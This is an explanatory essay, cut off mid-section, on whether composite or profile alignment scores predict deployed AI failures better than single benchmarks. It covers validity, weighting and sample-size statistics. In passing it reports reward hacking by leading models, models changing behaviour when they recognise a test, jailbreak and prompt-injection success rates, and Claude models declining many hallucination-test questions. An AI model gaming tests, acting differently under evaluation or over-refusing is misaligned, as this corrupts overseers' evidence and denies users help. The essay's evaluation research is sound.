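# Do multi-dimensional alignment scores predict real-world AI failures better than single-metric benchmarks?

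## The question and how it can be tested

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers, their users and the public intend. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this includes answering honestly, declining to help with serious crimes and keeping private information private. Benchmarks are one of the main tools developers use to check for such behaviour before they release a model. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. For example, a developer might give a model 400 harmful requests and report the share that it refuses. When the responses are free text, the scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses.

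People who never see a benchmark's tasks rely on its scores. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), benchmark scores shape evaluations before release, procurement guidelines and model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with a model. In a policy brief, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns that companies make sweeping claims based on narrow tests, and that these claims influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems. People who rely on the scores want to know how a model will behave after release, but a benchmark score is at best indirect evidence of that. Many researchers argue that measuring several aspects of alignment would give better warning than any one number. The claim is plausible and testable, but no published study appears to have made the comparison directly on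 deployed models.

### Single metrics, composite scores and score profiles

A single-metric benchmark reports one number for one kind of behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A composite score combines measurements of several behaviours into one number, often by averaging them. A score profile lists those measurements separately. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, uses a composite score, which is the mean of a model's scores on five benchmarks.

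Suppose one model scores 95 on refusing harmful requests, 55 on honesty and 75 on privacy, while another scores 75 on all three. Both average 75, but a hospital that wants truthful summaries of patient records would have good reason to prefer the second model, and it could see that only from the separate scores. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) likewise warns that averaging across datasets can hide variation that matters.

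Composites and profiles are both "multi-dimensional" evaluations, but they can differ in how well they predict failures. The builder of a composite chooses one set of weights for every user and every kind of failure, while a profile leaves the weighting to the reader. With unlimited data, the profile could never be the worse basis for a forecast, since anyone who has it can compute the composite from it. But data on released models are limited. With ten measurements and twenty models, a statistician can find weights that fit past failures closely by chance and then forecast new ones badly. An equal-weight average avoids this problem because it has no weights to fit. Evidence that profiles predict failures is therefore not evidence that composites do, and a successful composite would not prove that anyone can make good use of the profile behind it.

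How much information a composite score loses depends on whether the behaviours it combines are correlated. If the models that most reliably refuse harmful requests were also the most honest and the most careful with private data, there would be a general alignment factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in many alignment scores. Merging the scores would then lose little information. Stewart and colleagues point out that a sum over uncorrelated behaviours can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. Such a sum cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, advise benchmark builders to measure the parts of a complex phenomenon separately, but they allow that combining several measures of one concept can help where no single measure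 is adequate.

Some composite scores also combine fewer distinct measures than they appear to. Four of HELM Safety's five datasets concern refusing harmful requests. In the June 2026 snapshot that Stewart and colleagues examined, almost every model passed almost every item on three of those four, with mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, still separated the models, with a pass rate of 0.67. For refusal, the leaderboard's average therefore came close to a single-metric benchmark with a constant added.

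### What counts as a real-world failure

In measurement research, a criterion is the later or outside outcome that a score is supposed to predict. "Real-world failure" can refer to several criteria, and a score might predict one well and another not at all.

The most direct criterion is the prevalence of a misbehaviour in production traffic. Production traffic means the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model, and prevalence is the share of them in which the misbehaviour occurs. A refusal rate is something else, because users do not ask for everything equally often. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a rough conversion:

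calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of such queries in real use

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Self-harm accounted for 0.05% of WildChat queries and sexual content for 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a ratio of roughly 800 to one. (Yu and colleagues print a lower failure frequency for sexual content, about one in 800, which does not follow from their inputs.) The conversion assumes that users' requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's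 and that every query on a topic is harmful. The result is better as an illustration than as an estimate, but it still shows that similar scores can go with very different amounts of failure.

Reported incidents, the cases that reach newspapers, databases or regulators, are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because their number depends on how many people use a model and whether anyone notices and reports the failure. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the study's standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, chiefly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. This harm was modelled, not observed, but a correlation between a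 score and raw incident counts might likewise be due to market share.

Severe failures that occur rarely are hard to detect by testing. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, about 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 conversations each will contain no instance of it. Finding no failures in 1,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. How often a failure occurs also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized platform at around $10,000 by multiplying a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the prevalence of risky queries, the rate of legal enforcement, the volume of queries and the average damages. Using damages from the high end of the distribution raises the estimate about a hundredfold, although the benchmark score stays the same.

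Failure on an unseen test is the easiest criterion for researchers to obtain, but it is only a stand-in for the others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that results under controlled conditions support statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but that it is uncertain how far they carry over to another context. In Stanford HAI's article, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford describes a medical case that shows how this transfer can fail. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with the condition also contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. It would also have scored well on new images from the same collection, but the patients who need the model have not yet been diagnosed and so have no tube.

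Deployment simulation comes closer to real use. A developer has an unreleased model respond to real past conversations, then uses the responses to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. That estimate is still a forecast until someone compares it with how the model behaves once released.

### Predictive, incremental and construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of people long before computer scientists did. Suppose a university admits engineering students by a mathematics exam. If applicants with high scores go on to earn better first-year marks, the exam has predictive validity, meaning that an earlier score predicts a later outcome. If the applicants' school grades alone predict those marks about as well as grades and exam together, the exam has little incremental validity, which is how much a measurement improves a prediction beyond the measurements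 already in use. And if the exam questions are so wordy that slow readers fail them, its construct validity is doubtful, because the score reflects reading speed and not just the mathematical ability it is supposed to measure.

A test can have one of these properties without the others. The wordy exam might predict marks very well if the coursework is wordy too. An exam that measures mathematics perfectly might not predict marks at all if every admitted student is good enough at mathematics and the differences in their marks depend on diligence. For alignment scores, the decisive property is incremental validity, which is whether measurements of a model's honesty, handling of private data and conduct under pressure improve the forecast of failures once a buyer knows its refusal rate. It also matters whether the improvement remains when someone combines those measurements into one number.

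One threat to construct validity is what researchers call a capability confound, where a safety score may mostly reflect how capable the model is. For example, one item in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", but a model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models across dozens of benchmarks and found that BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy might still predict failures after release if more capable models fail less, but a buyer who already had a reasoning score would learn little from it. It is also often the only bias result that commercial developers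 report.

A composite can be useful without measuring one coherent thing. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors give to newborn babies and which adds up five distinct indicators that need not correlate with one another. One could defend an alignment composite in the same way, as a practical warning sign with no single trait behind it, but then only its record of predicting failures would justify using it.

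A score can be repeatable without being valid. In a demonstration in *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored treatment plans for nineteen rheumatology cases in two separate runs, and the two alignment scores agreed across the runs at 0.83 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The demonstration did not establish whether either score tracked the quality of care or later harm. The same judge rated human experts' plans above the AI's for conformity with policy, but level with or below them for use of evidence, so the comparison depended on which score was used.

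*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a framework for judging measures of machine-written text, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score rather than of the test itself. On that view, a refusal benchmark can be valid evidence of how a model handles blunt harmful requests but poor evidence of how it behaves as a tutor. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists the prediction of external criteria as one of Messick's six aspects of validity and describes it as the one most familiar to machine-learning practitioners. Published benchmarks suggest that practitioners nonetheless do little to check it.

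### How often researchers check the link

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks of every kind, selected from 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences up to 2024. They had 29 experts code each article for what it claimed to measure and how. Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, though in some of these the only evidence was the authors' suggestion that their design better captured what users wanted. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most articles could not tell a real difference from noise.

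The review found that 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is its closest measure of predictive validity. The share that tested whether results predicted outcomes after release is probably much smaller. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts coded the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

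Yu and colleagues looked at safety benchmarks alone, 210 of them, and found a similar distance between test and outcome:

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only predefined, known risks | 170 (81%) |
| Use the share of passes and failures as the main or only metric | 166 (79%) |
| Rely on single-turn exchanges, one prompt and one response | 143 (68%) |
| Ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
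| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

Few of these benchmarks tie their scale to anything measured in real-world use. One exception that Yu and colleagues single out is MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark that links its fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance. Nobody knows, for example, whether cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 halves the harm that users encounter. The counts come from hand coding, and Yu and colleagues describe them as indicative trends.

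For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and companies. They found a gap between the benchmarks' intended and actual usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. The developers named two obstacles: raters struggle to agree on what counts as unsafe, and there is no clear method for dealing with threats to external validity (whether results hold outside the test). Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

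Test scores may predict real-world failures even though the link is untested, but there is some direct reason to doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the research for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and behaviour in the world, which affects both what models can do and how they tend to behave. It cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. A profile that included a measure of such errors would have shown the change, which is the best argument for measuring more than one thing, but somebody would have had to think of that measure in advance.

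### A fair comparison, step by step

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, describes a procedure close to what the question requires. A regulator takes the test results that a developer has submitted and builds a further set of tests. The developer reads a description of the new tests and, without being able to run the model on them, predicts whether it will succeed on each one. The regulator then runs the tests and grades the predictions. The fair comparison set out below adapts this procedure by replacing the second set of tests with released models and real outcomes, and the developer's judgement with rival scores.

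1. The researchers choose the criterion and the period, for instance the share of conversations in the first three months after release in which a model invents a source. Whoever grades those conversations does not know the models' scores.
2. They score every model before release, in the version that users will receive. They name one single metric in advance, write down the formula for the composite and record the full profile. Anyone who picks the best of ten single metrics after the outcomes are known gives the single-metric side an unfair advantage.
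3. They set any weights on an older group of models whose failures are already on record.
4. They freeze the forecasts by depositing them, with a date, where nobody can change them.
5. They observe the outcome for every model, including those that the developer withdraws or patches.
6. They compare the three forecasts on models that played no part in setting the weights, and compare all of them with simple baselines.

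Test scores need to be compared with simple baselines. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents (models that act through software tools), shows why. One of the tests, R-Judge, uses F1, a metric that combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe cases that the model catches. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Forecasts of failures need similar checks, and the obvious baselines are a constant guess, the failure rate of the developer's previous model and a general capability score. Chan also suggests a human baseline, a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A composite score that cannot beat this group's forecasts is not worth the effort of assembling.

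A test should count overestimates and underestimates of danger separately. As Chan notes, underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator who punishes only underestimates will encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. One remedy is to grade the reasoning along with the forecast.

Even a carefully designed study has some difficulties. Developers may hold back or retrain models that score badly, so nobody learns how those models would have behaved after release, just as the university never learns how its rejected applicants would have done. The released models then all score near the top of the scale, which can make a good test look useless. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. Averaging doesn't correct for this, because a model that behaves better than usual in all five component tests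 gets an inflated composite score too. Chan also raises a more basic objection, that a developer in doubt about a model could skip the predictions and run a wider range of tests. That may be sensible for one release, but a buyer would still not know which published score to trust.

### Why a few models give weak answers

The usual summary of such a comparison is a rank correlation, the agreement between two orderings of the same models. It runs from −1, where one ordering reverses the other, to +1, where they are identical. The common version is Spearman's rho. When there are no ties, it is

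ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E from safest to least safe, and their failure rates after release put them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four models are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. The calculation ignores the size of the gaps. A score could order the models perfectly while its forecasts of prevalence were wrong by a factor of a hundred, so a full comparison also needs a measure of the error in the predicted rates.

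With few models, chance can produce a sizeable correlation or hide a real one. Suppose a composite score correlates at 0.50 with later failure rates (ordered so that a positive value means a correct forecast) across 18 models, the number that *Safety, or Just Capability?* could compare on all three of its main benchmarks. A 95% interval can be calculated with the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which turns 0.50 into 0.549. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), here 1/√15 or 0.258. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.043 and 1.055, which convert back to correlations of roughly 0.04 and 0.78. The composite could therefore be anything from nearly worthless to an excellent predictor. The interval for Spearman's rho is slightly wider.

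| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
| 53, as in Desai and colleagues | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| 81, as in Stewart and colleagues | 0.32 to 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

Showing that one score predicts failures better than another is harder than showing that either one predicts them. Suppose that, across the same models, the single metric correlates with failures at 0.50, the composite correlates with them at 0.60, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.80. A standard test for correlations that share an outcome would need about 105 models for this difference to reach the conventional 5% threshold. With 18 models, the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

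Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every model as an independent case. Stewart and colleagues point out that models from one developer share training pipelines, and 32 of their 81 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Desai and colleagues resample whole model families when they compute their intervals, so that near-identical models are not counted as independent cases. If models within a family behave almost alike, their 53 models from 31 families amount to at most 31 independent cases.

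## How several measurements are combined into one alignment score

Two evaluators can run the same tests on the same models and publish different rankings, because each has to decide how to put the results on one scale, how much weight to give each test and how to treat a single very bad result. These decisions also help determine whether a composite score predicts failures better than the single metrics it combines.

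### Reasons to combine tests

The most obvious reason to use several measurements is coverage, since a developer who measures only refusals learns nothing about invented facts or leaked data. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and different tests exposed different weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons. Anthropic's Claude models followed complex instructions well but were more prone to certain jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Both companies cautioned that these were artificial stress tests and might not reflect behaviour in real use.

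A second test can also show whether a model did well on the first by doing worse at something else. In the same exercise, the Claude models avoided false statements by declining to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of hallucination (invented facts). They would have scored well if only false statements were counted, even though declining so often made them much less useful. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts that try to extract dangerous information, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI ranks models by their risk score and prints the rate at which they refuse harmless requests beside it. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), also tests both harmful and legitimate requests.

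Averaging also reduces noise. If a model passes 67% of 400 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives that figure a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The average of five such tests has a standard error of about 1.1 points, provided that their errors are independent. A developer could get the same reduction by running one test with 2,000 prompts, so reducing noise is not in itself a reason to measure more behaviours. Averaging also does not remove errors that the tests share. If one LLM judge grades all five tests and is too lenient towards long answers, long answers will inflate the composite score.

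A composite score also reduces what developers gain from optimising for one test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking, in which an AI agent maximises its score without performing the intended task, emerges spontaneously in leading models. The paper uses past incidents to identify eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks. If a model exploits such a flaw to gain 30 points on one of five tests, its average rises by only 6. This protection disappears if all five tests have the same flaw, and developers can still raise the average by working on whichever component is easiest to improve.

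### From raw results to a ranking

An evaluator first has to make all the tests point the same way. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is good and a high rate of successful attacks is bad, so one of them needs reversing. The next step is usually to standardise each test, which means subtracting the mean across models and dividing by the standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

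Without this step, equal weights do not give the tests equal influence. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on an easy test and 15 points on a hard one. Scoring one standard deviation above the mean on the hard test raises a model's plain average of the two by 7.5 points, but doing so on the easy test raises it by only 0.75.

Standardising gives the tests equal influence, but it also makes a one-point lead on the easy test count as much as a ten-point lead on the hard one. If the easy test has 400 prompts and a typical pass rate of 94%, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so much of the magnified difference may be chance. Standardised scores also depend on which models are in the group. Adding a model that does terribly on one test increases the spread on that test, which shrinks the standardised gaps between the other models. Two of those models can then swap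 ranks in the combined score even though their own results haven't changed.

Once the scores are on one scale, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. Suppose model A scores 95, 95, 95 and 40 on four dimensions, and model B scores 80 on all of them. Model A has the higher mean, 81.25 against 80, because its three high scores offset the low one. Under a minimum rule, which uses each model's lowest score, B scores higher, 80 against 40.

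Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, looked for something between these extremes. Their leaderboard ranked 26 models on safety and capability together. They rejected the plain mean because it rewards a developer just as much for raising one score and ignoring the other as for raising both. They also rejected the root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging them and so favours high peaks. The rule they chose measures how close a model comes to a perfect result on both:

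combined score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Here x is safety and y is capability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The same idea extends to four scores:

| Rule | Model A (95, 95, 95, 40) | Model B (80, 80, 80, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 84.7 | 80 |
| Mean | 81.25 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 76.5 | 80 |
| Closeness to a perfect result | 69.7 | 80 |
| Minimum | 40 | 80 |

A scoring rule that rewards balance can still hide a weakness among the measurements it doesn't balance. Libra-Leaderboard's formula balances safety against capability, but not the safety tests against one another. Its top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most safety tasks but struggled on one that tested robustness to prompt extraction. The formula also confounds safety with capability, since the more capable of two equally safe models gets the higher score.

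The minimum rule treats a 40 for privacy as worse than a 60 for honesty, which makes sense only if the two scales are comparable. It is also sensitive to noise, so adding more tests tends to lower a model's score even if the model is no worse on the new ones. If a model's true score is 80 on every test and each test has a standard error of 3 points, its lowest observed score will average about 76.5 across five tests and 74.6 across seventeen.

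The best rule depends on which failure the score is supposed to predict. Attackers look for a model's weakest point, so the lowest score is a sensible guide to deliberate misuse. In ordinary use, the total number of failures is a sum of the failure rates for each kind of request, weighted by how common that kind is. In the figures Yu and colleagues used for Claude 3 Haiku, the equal-weight average of the failure rates on self-harm and sexual content is 8.7%, but the average weighted by how often users raise each topic is about 15%.

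Few evaluators have such data on usage, so most choose weights largely by judgement. Model A loses its lead over model B if the weight on its weak dimension rises from 25% to 28%, with the other three sharing the rest equally. No one could defend choosing one of those weights over the other on principle. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes one response, a grading system that users can adjust for different purposes. But changing the weights cannot make up for missing tests, and that version had tests for only seven of its 13 hazard categories.

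A single number can also look more exact than it is. *Safety Benchmark for AI*, a ranking by the software vendor Superagent, averages scores for resistance to prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy, which the company presents as measures of readiness for production. GPT-5 came first with 83 out of 100, and the tenth model scored 77. If each of the three scores came from 400 prompts with a pass rate near 80%, a gap of less than about 3.2 points between two models could plausibly be due to chance. GPT-5's two-point lead over the three models tied at 81 would fall within that margin.

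### When a composite predicts better than its parts

A short formula gives the conditions under which an equal-weight composite is a good predictor. Let k be the number of standardised measures, v their average correlation with the criterion and c their average correlation with one another. The composite then correlates with the criterion at

R = kv / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

The numerator is the covariance between the criterion and the sum of the measures, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that sum. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)c, because each of the k measures has a variance of 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different measures adds c.

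Suppose a developer has five measures that each correlate with later failures at 0.4 (with signs set so that a positive value means a correct forecast). If the measures correlate with one another at 0.2, R is 2/√9, or 0.67, far better than any of them alone. If they correlate at 0.8, R is 2/√21, or 0.44, hardly better than a single measure. Adding more measures of the same kind would not help much, because R cannot rise above v/√c, which is 0.45 in this case. A developer who already has one refusal test therefore gains little from four more, but might gain a lot from a test of something different that also predicts failures.

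The formula also shows when a composite does worse than its best part. Dividing R by v gives

R / v = √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

With five measures and c = 0.2, this ratio is 1.67, so the composite predicts failures better than the best single measure only if that measure's correlation with failures is less than 1.67 times the average. Suppose that one measure correlates with failures at 0.6 and the other four at 0.1. The average is 0.2, so R is 0.33, well below the best single measure's 0.6. Even optimal weights would raise the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.601, because the other four measures add almost no predictive information to the first. If those four correlated with failures at 0.3 instead, the equal-weight composite would reach 0.60 and match the best single measure. With c = 0.8, the ratio falls to 1.09, and a single measure needs only a small advantage over the others to predict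 failures better than the composite.

So the case for composites depends on how strongly alignment tests correlate with one another and how strongly each test correlates with failures after release. There is much less evidence on the second correlation.

### Fitted weights and equal weights

The weights can be fitted to past failures so that the measures that best predict them count for more, but with few models, much of the fit can be due to chance. Ten measures of pure noise, fitted to the failure rates of twenty models, will on average appear to explain 10/19 of the variation, or 53%. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7, which would disappear when the same weights were applied to twenty new models.

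The table uses a standard approximation to estimate how fitted weights for five measures will perform on new models. The measures correlate with one another at 0.2, and each figure in the table is a correlation with failures.

| How the five measures correlate with failures | Best single measure | Equal weights | Weights fitted on 20 models | Weights fitted on 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
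| One at 0.6, four at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One at 0.6, four at 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

When all the measures are about equally good, fitting weights only adds error. When they differ moderately, fitted weights beat equal ones with 100 models but not with 20. In the last row, where most of the measures are nearly worthless, fitted weights beat equal ones even with 20 models, but the one good measure alone beats both. The table favors the single measure because it assumes that the developer knows in advance which one is best.

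The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He argued that a simple sum of relevant measures often predicts about as well as a carefully fitted formula, and better than expert judgement. He assumed that someone has chosen relevant measures and knows whether a high value of each is good or bad. In alignment testing, it may be unclear whether a high value is good. A high refusal rate might mean that the model correctly refuses dangerous requests, or that it also turns away people who need help.

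### A composite that lost to one of its parts

Research on text quality provides an example of what happens when a measure points the wrong way. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, wanted a cheap way to grade answers in a network where many participants run language models and earn rewards according to quality. Their composite had six dimensions, with weights that they set in advance:

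- semantic quality, or how well the answer preserves the intended meaning (25%)
- structure, such as length, format and repetition (20%)
- fit between question and answer (15%)
- agreement among automatic evaluators (15%)
- the general reputation of the model that wrote the answer (15%)
- that model's quality for its cost (10%)

They compared the composite with a reference score on 2,000 answers from question-answering and summarisation tasks. They reported Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's correlation.

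| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| Semantic quality alone | 0.733 | 0.776 |
| Composite with the original weights | 0.513 | 0.682 |
| Composite with equal weights | 0.447 | 0.643 |
| Composite without question–answer fit and agreement | 0.760 | 0.800 |

The original composite did much worse than the best single evaluator because two of its dimensions, which together had 30% of the weight, were negatively correlated with the reference score. The Pearson correlation was −0.437 for question–answer fit and −0.384 for agreement among evaluators. If all the dimensions varied equally, these two would have cancelled nearly half of what semantic quality and structure contributed. Equal weights made the composite worse by raising the two dimensions' share to a third.

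Nobody could have predicted this from the names of the dimensions, and the direction of the correlation changed with the task. Question–answer fit correlated with the reference score at −0.571 on question answering but at 0.102 on summaries. For agreement among evaluators, the correlations were −0.553 and 0.188. An alignment composite could fail in the same way if a high score on one dimension is a good sign in ordinary conversation but a bad sign when a model is running software.

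Removing the two dimensions repaired the composite, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tian and colleagues describe no test on fresh data. They seem to have judged the improved version on the same answers that showed them what to remove. It beat the best single evaluator by only 0.006 on Pearson's measure and was still slightly behind on Spearman's. The reference score was also only a stand-in for human preference. The paper comes from a company, DGrid AI, and its table of the experimental set-up still contains a reminder to fill in the actual counts and models. Still, the original composite is a useful warning because it failed despite having reasonable dimensions and weights.

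### Two public safety rankings

Some evaluators avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate result for each measurement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, which OpenAI launched in 2025 with separate results for harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI ran those tests on its own models. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched an independent equivalent that covers many developers. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks, including tests of reward hacking, chemical and biological capabilities, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 with the chip company Nvidia, which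 cover business risks such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias.

The differences between models are large. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The reward-hacking test had only 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs. With a new set of scenarios, a gap as small as the one between 0.8% and 4.1% might disappear, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% very probably would not.

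These results don't show that a model's rank depends heavily on the test, although Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* draws that conclusion. Google's models do appear at the top of one list and the bottom of the other, but the good result belongs to Gemini 4 Argon and the bad one to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they don't show the same model changing rank. The coverage also places Anthropic's models near the top on both tests.

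Gray Swan's announcement and the news reports list results separately for each benchmark, so a buyer who wants one number has to combine them. A simple average of all 17 would give the 12 business benchmarks 71% of the weight and reward hacking 6%. That might suit a company that wants a customer-service chatbot, but not one that lets an agent change its software unsupervised. The average would also mix capability with behavior, since the chemical and biological benchmarks measure what a model can do and the reward-hacking benchmark measures how it behaves.

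Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers, and Nvidia helped build tests that were used to evaluate its own models. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, so that result shows no sign of favourable treatment.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI published one figure for each model in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The figure estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombined them. They then tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

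Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000.

A dollar figure, unlike a standardised score, means the same thing in every domain and does not depend on which other models FAR.AI tested. This makes taking the minimum easy, and the minimum suits the threat, because an attacker who only wants help with hacking pays $24, not $58. An average would be harder to calculate, because the researchers have only a lower limit for two of the four models, and averaging "more than $14,000" with other figures requires guessing.

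The dollar figure is a single metric because it measures only resistance to deliberate misuse, no matter how many attacks and domains contribute to it. A model that is expensive to jailbreak could still invent legal cases for an honest user. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The estimates assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own software. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The researchers did not check whether models that are cheaper to jailbreak are misused more after release.

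### Testing several dimensions in the same response

A composite score built from separate tests doesn't show whether the same response fails in more than one way. In *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) argue that people need responses that are safe, consistent with human values and culturally appropriate all at once. Their benchmark, Mis-Align Bench, tests the three together.

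Checking each response on every dimension shows whether failures overlap, which separate scores for each dimension cannot show. Suppose two models each pass 90% of checks on safety, 90% on values and 90% on culture. If one model's failures all occur in the same responses, 90% of its responses pass every check, but if the other's failures never coincide, only 70% do. Any formula that uses only the three scores would rate the models equally.

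To build the benchmark, Naseem and colleagues started with an existing collection of users' prompts. A small language model, Mistral-7B, sorted the prompts into 14 safety topics, 56 value topics and 42 cultural topics. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote extra prompts for topics that had fewer than 100. Removing near-duplicates left 47,799 prompts, and four larger models wrote candidate responses to them. Llama-3.1-8B then gave each response a yes or no on safety, values and culture. A response counted as aligned only if it passed all three checks, which is equivalent to taking the minimum of the three yes-or-no scores.

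The researchers then compared general-purpose aligned models with versions that they had trained further on one dimension. They report three figures for each model:

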